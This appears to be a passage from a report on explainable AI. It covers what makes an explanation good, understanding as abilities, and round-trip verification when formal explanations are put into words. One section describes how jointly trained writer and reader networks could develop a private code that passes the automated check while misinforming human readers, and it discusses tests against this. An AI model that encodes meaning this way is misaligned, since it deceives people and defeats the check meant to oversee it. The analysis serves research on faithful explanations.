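However, the plausibility check compares explanations with experts' own annotations, so it could reject faithful explanations that reveal a problem with the model. Suppose a program diagnoses a lung disease from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful explanation would highlight the label, which no physician would have marked, and could fail the check before anyone tested its fidelity. Pinto and Paquette treat a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a problem with the model, which is what an engineer needs to know. Yet they also make plausibility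 a precondition of intelligibility, and therefore of usefulness, so an explanation that exposed the problem would not count as useful. It would be better to test fidelity first and to treat a faithful but implausible explanation as a reason to inspect the model.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

All these proposals depend on what "understand" means. Buschmeier and colleagues observe in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) that researchers broadly agree that understanding is the goal but know little about what forms it takes or how to measure it. Speith and colleagues propose describing understanding by what a person can do. Abilities are easier to observe than mental representations, and philosophers, psychologists and educational researchers already describe understanding in terms of abilities.

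Speith and colleagues distinguish six groups of abilities, arranged roughly from least to most demanding. A hypothetical accident shows how they differ. A plastic bag blows in front of a self-driving car. The car's learned object detector classifies the bag as solid, and a fixed rule requires emergency braking for any solid object within the stopping distance. The car brakes hard, and a van hits it from behind.

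| Ability | What the person can do | What an explanation of the braking has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | grasp what a piece of information refers to | a message that the car braked for an object ahead |
| Assessing | judge whether the behaviour was adequate | the camera image, which shows that the object was a bag |
| Predicting | anticipate what the system will do | the braking rule, and the kinds of object that the detector mistakes for solid ones |
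| Intervening | change something to reach a goal | what would have prevented the braking, and how that change would affect the detection of real obstacles |
| Explaining | state the causes, or the parts and how they interact | the chain from the camera image through the detector and the rule to the brakes |
| Designing | specify a system that meets given requirements | all the components, how they work together and which requirements they satisfy |

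The order is only approximate. Speith and colleagues note that someone without the relevant background knowledge may be able to explain an output but not assess it. An engineer might trace the braking through every component without knowing how a careful driver would have reacted to the bag. Not every explanation should aim for the more demanding abilities, because the ability that matters depends on the purpose. In Speith and colleagues' hiring example, April needs to assess whether her rejection was fair. An auditor must assess the system's statistics and predict that it will remain fair, and a developer repairing an unfair system must be able to intervene in it.

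A claim that an explanation is good for passengers must therefore specify which ability it improves. The same explanation can help with one ability and harm another. For example, "The car braked for an object ahead" enables passengers to recognise why they were thrown forward, but it may make them worse at assessing the braking, because they will probably imagine a real obstacle. Researchers who tested only recognition would judge the explanation successful.

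Abilities are practical to test. Earlier studies, for example, asked people to work out a decision tree's output, or which values they would have to change to get a different output. Speith and colleagues know of no study that has tested the ability to design a system, because the task is usually too difficult for an experiment.

A person can have an ability without knowing the reason, as when someone who rides in the car every day learns to predict when it will brake but has no idea why. Speith and colleagues acknowledge that prediction does not always require causal knowledge, and they offer their account as a tool for research on explainability, not as a definition of understanding in general. Leue and colleagues, however, hold that a person understands an explanandum if and only if they have one or more of the abilities. This condition seems too weak. A passenger who can only read the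 message about an object ahead has the ability to recognise it, and would count as understanding the accident.

### Comprehending the form and interpreting the content

According to Leue and colleagues, an explanation can fail because its presentation is not *comprehensible* to the target group or because its content is not *interpretable*. They use the same abilities to separate these failures, seeing comprehension as a form of recognising and placing interpretation somewhere between assessing and designing.

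Suppose the car shows its passenger the camera image with some areas coloured red. The passenger doesn't know that red marks the areas that influenced the braking, so comprehension fails. Speith and colleagues warn that such maps may mean nothing to laypeople without labels. A legend would solve this problem by making clear that the bag influenced the braking, but the passenger might still wonder whether the car mistook the bag for something else or brakes for bags on purpose. Larger type or better colours would not answer this question. The passenger needs different content, namely that the detector classified the bag as solid.

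Researchers can distinguish the two failures by asking the passenger first what the red areas stand for and then whether the car was right to brake. With only the second question, the designers could not tell from a wrong answer whether to redraw the picture or choose other information.

The boundary between presentation and content is not always sharp. Leue and colleagues count the amount of information as part of presentation, but leaving something out also changes the content. If the message omits that the object was a bag, the passenger has less to read and can no longer judge the car's mistake.

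### Content, scope and timing

To choose the content, a designer has to know what the recipient wants to find out. Hoffman and colleagues list ten questions that lead people to look for an explanation. Some concern a single event, such as "What did it just do?" and "Why didn't it do z?". Others concern the system in general, such as "How does it work?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?". The recipient's question therefore also determines the explanation's *scope*. A local explanation is enough for a passenger who wants to know why the car braked this morning, but a passenger deciding whether to take the car on a windy day needs a global one. *Explainability Fact Sheets* recommends giving users some control, for instance by letting them choose which alternative a counterfactual compares with the actual outcome.

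The right level of complexity is harder to determine. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings of 30 scenarios and found that the most satisfying explanations were mostly neither too simple nor too complex. But the participants judged what was too complex, so designers cannot tell from this result how complex to make an explanation.

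Two groups may also need the same reason in different forms. Speith imagines a care robot that has just tried to resuscitate a patient. It gives the doctor a status code for the patient's heart and the number of the regulation that required resuscitation, but tells the patient about the heart attack in everyday words. Both messages come from the same record of the robot's decision.

An explanation can come before, during or after the event it explains. Leue and colleagues define this timing by comparing the time of the explanation, *t<sub>E</sub>*, with the time of the explanandum, *t<sub>X</sub>*, so *t<sub>E</sub>* < *t<sub>X</sub>* means that the explanation comes first. In one of their examples, a traffic management system tells a passenger, Alice, about roadworks on her usual route before she notices the detour, so she does not have to work out what is happening.

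*A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers* (Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, 2023) points out that an explanation given well before an event can be more detailed than one given during an emergency manoeuvre. While the car is braking, there is time to say "Braking!" but not to explain the object detector. The passenger can hold on, which may be the most useful thing to do at that moment, but has learned almost nothing about the cause. Schwammberger's definition counts only the gain in understanding, so such a warning would hardly qualify as good unless the designers also gave it a goal, such as preventing injuries.

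Buiten and colleagues cite research in which people required explanations when a robot deviated from its planned route. The engineers wanted to know what the robot believed and what it was trying to do, and in critical situations people may ask for continuous data on the machine's condition. These findings support explaining unexpected behaviour, but they don't show whether an explanation works better before or after the deviation. According to Leue and colleagues, Bairy and colleagues propose choosing the moment based on the recipient's level of attention. A system would then need to estimate whether a passenger is watching the road or asleep.

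### The same accident for a passenger, an engineer and a lawyer

After the collision with the van, a passenger, an engineer from the manufacturer and a lawyer for the van's driver all want to know why the car braked. Explanations for them might differ as follows.

| | Passenger | Engineer | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | to decide whether to keep using the car | to prevent a repetition | to establish who is liable |
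| Main ability | assessing | explaining and intervening | assessing |
| Content | the car mistook a bag for a solid object | camera images, the detector's outputs, measured distances and the braking rule | evidence of a defect or of someone's fault, and of its part in the collision |
| Scope | mostly local | local and global | local, with failure rates for all cars of this type |
| Form | a short message with a picture | logs and logical expressions | a report that a non-expert can follow |
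| Timing | a warning during the braking, the reason afterwards | afterwards | afterwards, with a record of earlier explanations |

The lawyer's column follows from what a claimant has to prove. According to Buiten and colleagues, a claim against the producer generally requires a defect that caused the harm. The defect could be a failed sensor, or insufficient design or training for the setting in which the system operates. In the second case, the lawyer would want to know whether the detector's training data included windy streets with litter. A claim against the user requires a breach of duty that caused the harm. The court may need to know when the user could rely on the car, what information they had to check its decisions, and whether they could override it.

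Courts may also need what Buiten and colleagues call *second-order explanations*, which concern the explanations users received before and during operation. If the manufacturer argues that the passenger should have taken over, the court has to find out whether the car displayed a message asking the passenger to do so. The car would therefore have to store its messages and the times it displayed them. The internal explanation of the braking contains none of this information.

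The legal question can also differ from the technical one. Buiten and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that discriminates against a group. The engineer will look for bias in the training data, but the court has to decide whether the outcome violated the right not to be discriminated against. They add that a court may sometimes be able to attribute liability without knowing in detail what happened inside the system. Producers should not escape liability by saying that nobody knows why an AI system acted as it did, and should have to explain how they dealt with its unpredictability.

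Such an account describes the manufacturer's conduct, not the car's behaviour, so one can't deduce it from models of the car and its surroundings. The definition of correctness would have to allow other sources, such as test reports and records of design decisions, before such an explanation could be good. Buiten and colleagues derive the needs they describe from liability law, but whether a particular report helps lawyers assess a claim still has to be measured. "Lawyers" may also be too broad a group for this test, because the van driver's lawyer is looking for a defect and the manufacturer's lawyer wants to show there was none.

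### Whether truth belongs in the definition

A false report would be dangerous in court, and everyone in this debate prefers true explanations to false ones. They disagree about whether falsehood makes an explanation bad, makes it no explanation at all, or is separate from how good it is. Schwammberger takes the first position, making correctness a condition of goodness.

Leue and colleagues' final definition requires an explanation to be "provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to understanding. Under this definition, false information is not an explanation, and neither is true information if nobody has shown that it improves understanding. They argue that explanations based on false information are undesirable, particularly when the aim is trust. Their definition is most attractive for certification, because a manufacturer could not advertise a system as explainable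 if it produced only plausible accounts.

Under this definition, every explanation is correct and good, so the correctness and goodness requirements that Leue and colleagues list for explanations become redundant. If one branch of an explanation tree were wrong, engineers could not say that the system gave a wrong explanation, and they would have no other word for what it gave. They would also need a user study to find out whether a message was an explanation. Leue and colleagues concede that something need not be correct or have a measured benefit to be an explanation.

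Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, defend the third position. They regard explainability and truth as complementary but different. Wrong explanations can be of high quality, especially in science. Ptolemy's astronomy, for instance, explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, although it wrongly placed the earth at the centre. Highly correct information may also explain very little. Sovrano and colleagues adapt criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for replacing vague concepts with exact ones. They ask how many relevant aspects the information covers and in how much detail, how clear it is, and how useful it is for producing explanations. They leave measures of soundness out of explainability because they equate soundness with truth.

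It makes sense to score clarity and truth separately, because designers then know which to improve. But Sovrano and colleagues want metrics that suit the European Union's AI Act, which was then a proposal. They require such a metric to measure how well explanations allow people to assess risks to fundamental rights. An invented reason, however clear, is no basis for assessing a risk, so a metric for this purpose must also take truth into account.

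The ability a study tests also affects how independent understanding is from truth. People can find a false explanation clear and satisfying, but it is harder to predict a system's behaviour from one. Pinto and Paquette note that accurate prediction requires a faithful explanation. Suppose researchers give owners the false message about the cable and ask whether the robot will cross the threshold once the cable is gone. The owners will say yes, but the robot will not cross. If the researchers ask only whether the robot can cross now, the owners will correctly say no. A test of understanding can therefore expose a falsehood only if one of its questions happens to depend on it, whereas Schwammberger's separate check of correctness does not rely on the choice of questions.

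Useful simplifications are the most serious challenge to requiring that explanations be true. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that some falsehoods, which she calls felicitous, contribute to understanding. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. "The car brakes for anything in its way" is a similar simplification. It is false because the car drives over leaves, but a passenger who believes it will know what to expect on almost every journey, and can remember it more easily than a list of object types.

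Speith also allows simplifications, and compares them with Newton's laws of motion, which are approximately true at speeds well below that of light. The simpler explanation must concern the same explanandum as the full one and should approximate it under certain conditions. This argument is strongest when recipients have little time and designers know how recipients will use the information. It is much weaker in court, where the outcome may depend on an exception that the designers left out.

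Schwammberger's definition allows simplifications, because only *E<sub>c</sub>* has to be correct, while the explanation that people receive has to "stem from" it. When Leue and colleagues restate goodness as a requirement, they drop this distinction and require the explanation itself to be correct, which rules out the sentence about anything in the car's way. Schwammberger's version therefore seems better, and it also lets engineers call a wrong explanation an explanation.

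But Schwammberger does not define "stems from", and even a mistranslation stems from the original expression. Speith's comparison with Newton suggests a stricter reading. A simpler explanation could replace the correct one for a group if it leads the group's members to the same predictions and decisions within a stated range of situations. "The car brakes for anything in its way" would meet this condition for passengers in ordinary traffic, but "The car braked for a pedestrian" would not, because a passenger who believed it would get out to look for an injured person.

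## Putting a formal explanation into words without making it false

A car can compute a correct formula to explain its braking and still display a false sentence, such as "The car braked for a pedestrian", because a program can introduce an error when it turns the formula into words. A proof of the formula does not cover this step, which Schwammberger calls "informalising" and regards as a challenge still to be tackled. The false sentence can still be comprehensible and interpretable as Leue and colleagues define these terms. Their correctness requirement should exclude it, but a program can only deduce formulas, so someone first has to decide which formula the sentence stands for.

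### One formula, several sentences

In Schwammberger's vacuum cleaner example, the internal explanation because(C, and(x2, y2)) links the emergency brake (C) to an obstacle in the way (x2) and an obscured sensor (y2). Suppose the robot brakes this hard only when both conditions hold, and steers around obstacles when its sensors are clear. Each of the following sentences sounds like a fair paraphrase of the formula but changes its meaning.

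| Sentence | What changed | What the owner may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot braked because something was in its way." | the sensor is missing | it will brake like this for every obstacle |
| "The robot brakes if something is in its way or a sensor is obscured." | "and" became "or" | a dirty sensor alone will stop it |
| "The robot braked because an obstacle was covering its sensor." | one condition now causes the other | moving the obstacle will also clear the sensor |
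| "The robot braked to protect its sensor." | a purpose replaced the conditions | the sensor was in danger |

Even the literal version, "The robot braked because something was in its way and a sensor was obscured", is ambiguous. It could mean that both conditions were necessary or that either would have been enough. Adding "neither alone would have made it brake" removes the ambiguity, but the formula does not contain this claim. It records only the transition that the robot took, and the model may have another in which an obstacle alone leads to braking. An engineer would have to search the whole model before approving the longer sentence.

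A picture has the same problem. An obstacle icon next to a sensor icon does not show whether both conditions were needed.

### Templates and language models

The safest way to produce the text is to use a fixed template, such as "The robot braked because two things were true at the same time: [condition] and [condition]." Engineers can review its wording once and reuse it. If the robot has 20 conditions, the template covers all 190 pairs of them.

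Someone also has to review the phrases that fill the gaps in the templates, and write a new phrase whenever the robot learns a new type of obstacle. Nested conditions need their own templates, because "A and B or C" can be read two ways in English. The results are repetitive, and a template written for technicians may not suit owners.

Using a language model avoids most of this work. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), explanations from language models are more plausible than those of other methods but aren't guaranteed to be faithful, and the same prompt can produce different explanations. Approving one sentence is therefore little evidence that the next is correct. Given the formula for the emergency brake, a model might produce any of the sentences in the table, all of which read well.

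These findings concern free-text explanations of a model's predictions. Rewording a verified formula is easier, because the formula contains everything the sentence should convey and a program can compare the two if it can turn the sentence back into a formula.

### Translating the text back

*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) automates this comparison. A verification certificate is a machine-readable record of why a system model satisfies or violates a property. The paper's certificates come from financial compliance workflows with 207 named states, such as "SanctionsScreening", and the intended readers are auditors and compliance officers.

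One neural network turns a certificate C into an English text. It can copy state names directly from the certificate, which prevents misspellings. A second network sees only the text and rebuilds a certificate C′ from it. A conventional program then breaks both certificates down into sets of facts, F(C) and F(C′). Each fact consists of a role and a value, for instance "second state on the path: SanctionsScreening". The program computes two scores:

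- Soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|, the share of rebuilt facts that were in the original.
- Coverage = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|, the share of original facts that survived.

In an example that passes, the certificate shows that a workflow can go from KYCVerification (a check of the customer's identity) through SanctionsScreening and CollateralCheck to SettlementFinal. This gives five facts: the four positions on the path and the target state. The text lists the states in the right order, the second network rebuilds the same path, and both scores are 5/5.

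The failing example concerns *k*-induction, a proof method that uses one set of states for the base case and another for the induction step. The certificate has three base states, two step states (TransactionLog and FinalApproval) and a three-state counterexample. The text wrongly lists RegCheck, a base state, as a step state in place of TransactionLog. The rebuilt certificate therefore contains one fact not in the original, and both scores are 7/8. Rodriguez and colleagues count a text as sound only if its soundness is exactly 1, so this one fails.

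A text can leave out a fact without failing. In another of their examples, the text omits one of eight facts, so its soundness is 7/7 and its coverage is 7/8. Rodriguez and colleagues treat coverage as an editorial choice: a reader can do without some states on a long path, but removing a state from a proof may invalidate it. If the facts for the vacuum cleaner are the brake and its two conditions, the sentence that mentions only the obstacle would have perfect soundness but a coverage of 2/3. An explanation of this kind needs a minimum coverage as well as soundness.

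### What the scores measured

Rodriguez and colleagues trained the networks on 5,841 certificates, with reference texts from 48 templates, and tested them on 420 others. The certificates belonged to twelve categories. The trained model has 37 settings for generating text. For some categories the program uses one fixed setting, and for the others it tries all 37 and keeps the text with the highest coverage. They also tested two large language models from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5.3) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each of these four models wrote texts for itself and the other three to read, giving 16 writer-reader pairs.

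| Method | Texts with no wrong facts |
|---|---|
| Trained model, best single setting | 61.7% |
| Trained model, best setting for each category | 78.6% |
| Trained model, selecting among 37 settings | 90.0% |
| The same, with templates not used in training | 82.4% |
| Best pair of language models, one attempt | 76.1% |

The 90% depends heavily on selection, and the program selects texts with the same round-trip check that later scores them. This is legitimate in use, because the program always has the original certificate and can keep trying until a text passes. But the figure measures how often the program finds a text that passes its own check, which may differ from how often the text is true.

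The comparison with language models is also uneven. The language models had only one attempt per certificate, and the trained model did worse than the best pair when it was also limited to one. Some of the language models' errors would hardly matter to a reader. For example, writing "CounterPartyExposure" with a capital P counts as inventing a state. Stronger language models have appeared since, and engineers could also give them several attempts, although Rodriguez and colleagues point out that this takes more time and money.

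A more serious problem is that the program's published extraction rules count states, their roles and some numbers as facts, but not the verdict. If the text in the passing example said that the property fails, and the second network still rebuilt the same path, both scores would remain 5/5. Confusing "and" with "or" in the vacuum cleaner example would also leave the scores unchanged, unless someone made the connective a separate fact.

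Such a comparison can overlook misleading wording in the reference texts themselves, so templates are faithful only if their reviewers notice it. One certificate for an unreachable target contains only the starting state, but its template adds that the execution "explores nearby states" without finding a path, which makes a definite negative result sound like an incomplete search. Another text begins "Verdict: YES" and then reports a violation of the property, because "YES" here means that the search found one. A compliance officer skimming the report could mistake this for an approval.

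### A code that only the networks share

Because the two networks train together, they could develop a private code. For example, the first could learn to write "base set" for the step states, and the second could learn to read it that way. Every certificate would then be translated into words and back correctly, but the words would misinform human readers.

Rodriguez and colleagues reply that training also rewards the first network for matching the templates, and that this network can use only 543 words and symbols, which leaves little room for hidden signals. They also damaged the texts before the second network read them. With the best single setting, the share of sound texts fell from 61.7% to 6.2% when they shuffled the words, to 17.1% when they swapped two state names, and to zero when they replaced the content with random words.

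These tests show that the second network depends on the words and their order, but not that it understands the words as people do, since shuffling would also destroy a code in which "base" meant "step". The template training is better evidence of that understanding, because a network that regularly confused the two terms would match the templates less well. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that they cannot fully rule out subtler forms of adaptation.

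Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, offer a more general defence of round trips. They had language models translate randomly generated formulas into English and then, in a fresh session, back into formulas. A theorem prover compared the results with the originals. A false text passes only if the model makes a second mistake that happens to undo the first. They put the probability of this at (1 − *p*<sub>I</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)*p*<sub>H</sub>, where *p*<sub>I</sub> is the chance of a correct text, *p*<sub>A</sub> the chance of reading a text correctly, and *p*<sub>H</sub> the chance that a misreading restores the original formula. If these are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, one text in 1,000 is false and still passes.

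The calculation works for accidental errors but not for a shared code, in which the second mistake reliably follows from the first. Every false text then passes, so with the same *p*<sub>I</sub>, one text in ten would be false and still pass.

The tests with language models suggest that shared conventions make some difference. The average score was 73.7% when the same model wrote and read the texts, and 69.7% when one model wrote them and another read them. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that each model has its own conventions, which other models do not always understand. Human readers may not understand them either.

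The obvious remedy is a reader that did not train with the writer. Rodriguez and colleagues propose freezing the reader network, training it on texts that people wrote, or regularly replacing it with a fresh one. But an independent reader still makes mistakes. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts the errors language models made when translating written requirements into a logic of events over time. The most common error, with 32 cases, was losing part of the requirement. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement.

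Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, found similar difficulties with two more recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Their round trip starts from the text of 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules. A model formalises each rule, puts the formula back into English and formalises the result again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. Before any repair, they were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the type of rule. The rules that repair failed to fix often combined "and" with "or" or contained an exception, whose meaning the round trip could reverse.

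One of the researchers then compared 25 original rules with their first formalisations, without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one was slightly wrong. But 8 of the 11 that had failed were also faithful, presumably because the error occurred later in the round trip. The sample is small, but it suggests that a failed round trip is a reason to recheck the first translation rather than proof that it was wrong.

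### Generated explanations with no formal original

Many explanations in everyday software are not derived from a formula, so a round trip cannot check them. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) studied such explanations in *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, using 58 reviews of the Spotify app whose writers needed something explained. ChatGPT 3.5 summarised each review, derived a requirement of the form "The system must explain...", and wrote an explanation to satisfy it. Four requirements engineers from an industrial automation manufacturer wrote their own requirement and explanation for each review.

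Eight other engineers from the company compared the requirements, and 14 users compared the explanations, without knowing which version came from ChatGPT. The engineers chose the human version in 296 of 464 cases (64%). The users chose the human explanation in 447 of 812 cases (55%) and had no clear majority on 31 of the 58 reviews.

Participants could give several reasons for each choice. The users' reasons, as a share of the choices for each version, were as follows.

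| Reason | When choosing ChatGPT's explanation | When choosing the human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 48% | 45% |
| Correctness | 41% | 38% |
| Clarity | 38% | 36% |
| Level of detail | 21% | 23% |
| Tone | 8% | 10% |
| Style | 5% | 6% |

Obaidi and colleagues conclude that users often preferred the generated explanations for their clarity and style, while correctness remained a problem. These figures don't support that contrast, because users gave nearly the same reasons for both versions and none of the differences was statistically significant. Another tally in the same paper gives different totals, with correctness cited far more often than relevance, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

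Participants who lacked the relevant knowledge could judge "correctness" by whether an explanation seemed correct, and the users did not need to know how Spotify works internally. ChatGPT relied on what it had learned in training, and the engineers who wrote the other versions did not work for Spotify. The study therefore compares how convincing the explanations were and cannot show how many were true.

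Current language models are far stronger than ChatGPT 3.5 and would probably do better in such a comparison. The newer experiments by Rodriguez and colleagues and by Amrollahi and colleagues test whether translation preserves meaning, not which text users prefer. But a better model would not solve the main problem. If a user asks in a review why the app skipped a song, no model can find the reason there, because it is in the app's data and program.

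### What a claim about the final text would need

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that this sentence is correct: "The robot braked because two things were true at the same time: something was in its way and a sensor was obscured." The manufacturer needs a correct internal explanation, including its assumptions, and a fixed logical reading of the sentence. The reading must specify whether "because" means only that both conditions were on the transition the robot took, or also that the robot would not have braked if either had been false. Everything in the reading must follow from the internal explanation or the verified models. The sentence may contain less information than the formula, but the manufacturer must specify what cannot be left out, which here includes the sensor.

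With a template, engineers can show once that the wording stays true to the formal explanation for all the phrases that may fill the gaps. With a language model, a program has to check every text before the owner sees it, using an independent reader and a list of facts that includes verdicts, negations, "and" and "or". If a text fails, the app can display the template instead, so a false alarm only makes the wording less elegant.

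A false text that passes the check is more serious than a correct one that fails, and a claim about generated text should include how often this happens. Rodriguez and colleagues measured false alarms and found that the second network misread 3.6% of the reference texts. They therefore call their 90% a lower bound on the share of faithful texts, but that holds only if hardly any false texts pass, which they did not measure. Engineers could measure it by planting errors in correct texts, such as removing a condition, replacing "and" with "or" or reversing the verdict, and counting how many the check misses.

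Owners must also understand the sentence in its logical sense. If most of them take "because two things were true" to mean that either would have been enough, they understand a different claim from the one the manufacturer proved.

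## Writing the criteria as requirements that can be tested

A manufacturer can discover such a misunderstanding before selling the robot only if someone has specified what owners should understand and how to check that they do. An explainability requirement specifies what the system must explain, to whom, in what context and to what standard. "The robot must explain its behaviour well" doesn't specify these things clearly, so developers don't know what to build and testers have no way to judge whether it works.

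### Nine general requirements

Leue and colleagues propose nine requirements that apply to any explainable system. They condensed the much longer list in Leue's thesis, leaving out many requirements that only some systems need.

| Requirement | What it demands | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Producibility | the explaining system has a means of producing explanations | |
| Understandability | the information contributes to the target group's understanding | presentation, content, timing, scope |
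| Presentation | the group can comprehend the form | models of the user, system and context |
| Content | the group can interpret the meaning | models of the user, system and context |
| Correctness | one can deduce the explanation from provably correct models | models of the system and context |
| Goodness | the explanation is correct and measurably helps the group understand | correctness, understandability |
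| Timing | the system can explain before, during or after the event | models of the user, system and context |
| Scope | the system can give local or global explanations | |
| Modelability | engineers can model the recipient, the context, the system and the explanation | |

The dependencies help engineers trace a failure. If owners do not understand why the vacuum cleaner braked, the message may have an unsuitable form or content, come at a bad time, or cover too much or too little. If the message is false, the engineers have to examine the models of the robot and its surroundings rather than reword the message.

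Leue and colleagues write that timing, scope and modelability "should" hold, and that the other six criteria "must". In requirements documents, "should" usually marks something desirable but optional. Yet correctness, which is compulsory, depends on modelability, because explanations are deduced from models. A team that adopts the list would therefore also have to require models of the system and its context.

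Leue and colleagues check the nine requirements against two traffic management scenarios. In one, Alice receives early notice about roadworks. In the other, Bob, an emergency driver, requests a route and live images at a crossing. Because Alice and Bob get different kinds of message at different moments, Leue and colleagues conclude that presentation and timing must adapt to the recipient while the system runs. They derive the need for correctness mainly from Bob, who relies on the answer to cross safely. They regard all nine requirements as confirmed.

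This is weak confirmation because the researchers who chose the requirements also invented the scenarios, and nobody built the system or received an explanation from it. Both stories also end well, so they can't show what to do when requirements conflict. If the system needs ten seconds to prove its answer and Bob reaches the crossing in five, it can be correct or on time, and the list does not give either priority. The scenarios also don't expose gaps in the list. The system has to know Alice's usual route, for example, but none of the nine requirements concerns privacy, although Leue's thesis has one on information security. Leue and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only a few cases and describe the list as high-level and incomplete.

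The nine requirements are also too general to test as they stand. "Any representative of the target group must comprehend the presentation" becomes testable once a team has named the group, chosen a question to ask its members, and decided how many of them have to answer correctly.

### Levels of explainability

Bersani and colleagues propose a scheme that can include such a pass mark. It starts with four levels of explainability, which they illustrate with the hospital example of a robot and a nurse competing for a medical kit.

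| Level | What the system does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ignores the need for explanations | the robot only carries out its mission |
| 2 | recognises the need and collects relevant data | sensors record speeds, positions and battery charge |
| 3, local | explains one event in its particular context | the nurse learns that, from the current positions, the robot's speed does most to reduce the nurse's chances |
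| 4, global | explains how changes in the context affect the outcome on average | the doctor learns that walking too fast can make the mission less likely to succeed |

At Levels 3 and 4, systems with a single agent are distinguished from systems with several agents, each of which observes only part of the context. When there are several agents, a program has to combine their partial views before it can explain anything.

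A contract that asks for "Level 2 explainability" should name the scale, because a Level 2 system already supplies explanations unprompted on the scale that Beyer and colleagues use, but only collects the data for them on the scale described in this report.

Each level has more detailed requirements. At Level 2, for instance, the target group must be able to interpret the factors, and the system must be able to measure them while it runs. At Level 3, the explanation must be a sum of these factors' effects. This suits methods such as LIME, but it seems too narrow for a general scheme. The vacuum cleaner's internal explanation, because(C, and(x2, y2)), is a logical expression, not a sum, so it would fail to meet Level 3 even if an engineer had proved it correct.

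### Setting a threshold for quality

A level describes what kind of explanation a system gives, but says nothing about how good the explanation is. Bersani and colleagues therefore add the condition

Q<sub>E</sub>(M) ≥ ε.

M is the means that produces the explanation E, Q<sub>E</sub>(M) measures E's quality, and ε is the minimum quality the stakeholders choose. Two ways to measure quality have been suggested.

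One option is to have nurses rate a sample of explanations from 1 to 5 and require an average of at least 4. Suppose 16 permanent nurses all give a 5, and four agency nurses who have never worked with the robot all give a 1. The average is (16 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 20 = 4.2, so the system passes even though every agency nurse gave the explanations the lowest rating.

The hospital could avoid this by requiring an average of at least 4 in each group, or a rating of 4 or 5 from at least 90% of the nurses. The system would fail both tests, because the agency nurses' average is 1 and only 80% of all the nurses gave a 4 or 5. Leue and colleagues' wording, "any representative", also rules out averaging across groups, but only if someone has noticed that agency nurses are a separate group. The ratings would measure only the nurses' satisfaction, even if all 20 were 5.

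The other measure needs no nurses. Several explaining programs each explain the same event, and the system passes if 1 − σ is at least 0.9, where σ is the spread of their explanations. Bersani and colleagues reason that an explanation is less useful if the programs disagree. They call σ the variance, although the symbol usually stands for the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. This makes a difference. Suppose four programs estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the robot's speed reduces the nurse's chances:

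| Estimates | Variance | 1 − variance | Standard deviation | 1 − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58, 0.60, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.014 | 0.986 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.224 | 0.776 |

In the second row, the highest estimate is four times the lowest, yet the system passes if σ is the variance. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so no set of estimates would score below 0.75. If σ is the standard deviation, the same estimates clearly fail. Bersani and colleagues warn that engineers must define the spread carefully for each form of explanation, so a requirement that uses this measure should include the formula and the scale.

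Agreement between explanations is also no evidence that they are true. Suppose the fastest robots happened to start closest to the kit in all the recorded missions. A model trained on these records may predict the winner from the robot's speed, even if the starting position decided the races. Four programs that explain this model could all give speed an importance of 0.60. Their spread would be zero and their score a perfect 1, but the nurse would learn the wrong reason for the robot's win. Engineers could find the error by simulating races in which only the speed changes.

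Neither measure detects a false explanation, so correctness needs a separate requirement that a high score cannot offset.

### Finding out what people need explained

Before setting thresholds, a team has to know which explanations people need. In *Requirements for cross-cutting qualities*, Groen, Deters and colleagues distinguish a stakeholder's needs from the requirements on a system. Needs depend more on the person than on the product. A sceptical user may want a detailed account of how a system reached its answer before trusting it, while a carefree user needs to hear about the system's limits to avoid trusting it blindly. Groen and colleagues sort explanation needs into five categories: interaction, system behaviour, domain knowledge, privacy and security, and the user interface.

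Asking people which explanations they need gives unreliable answers. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), by Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, describes two biases. If a researcher offers a particular explanation, people tend to accept because it seems to have no downside, which Droste and colleagues call the "why-not mentality". In practice, explanations can cause stress and add to a user's mental load. If the researcher instead asks an open question, people have to imagine which explanations they might have wanted, and their answers may not match what they would want in a real situation.

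In an earlier experiment, Deters's group made explanations available at every point in a program and recorded which ones participants opened. Opening an explanation takes time, so doing so is closer to a real choice. But a team using this method would have to write explanations for the whole program before learning which ones people want.

Deters and colleagues therefore looked for signs of a need for explanation that a program could detect while someone uses it. They asked 66 people which three programs they had used most recently, what they had needed explained, and how they had behaved and felt at the time. From the answers, they identified 17 kinds of user behaviour, eight system events, and 14 emotions and physical reactions.

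| Type of need | Needs reported | Behaviours or events reported with them |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 99 | 83 |
| System behaviour | 35 | 33 |
| Domain knowledge | 15 | 4 |
| Privacy and security | 11 | 1 |
| User interface | 3 | 3 |

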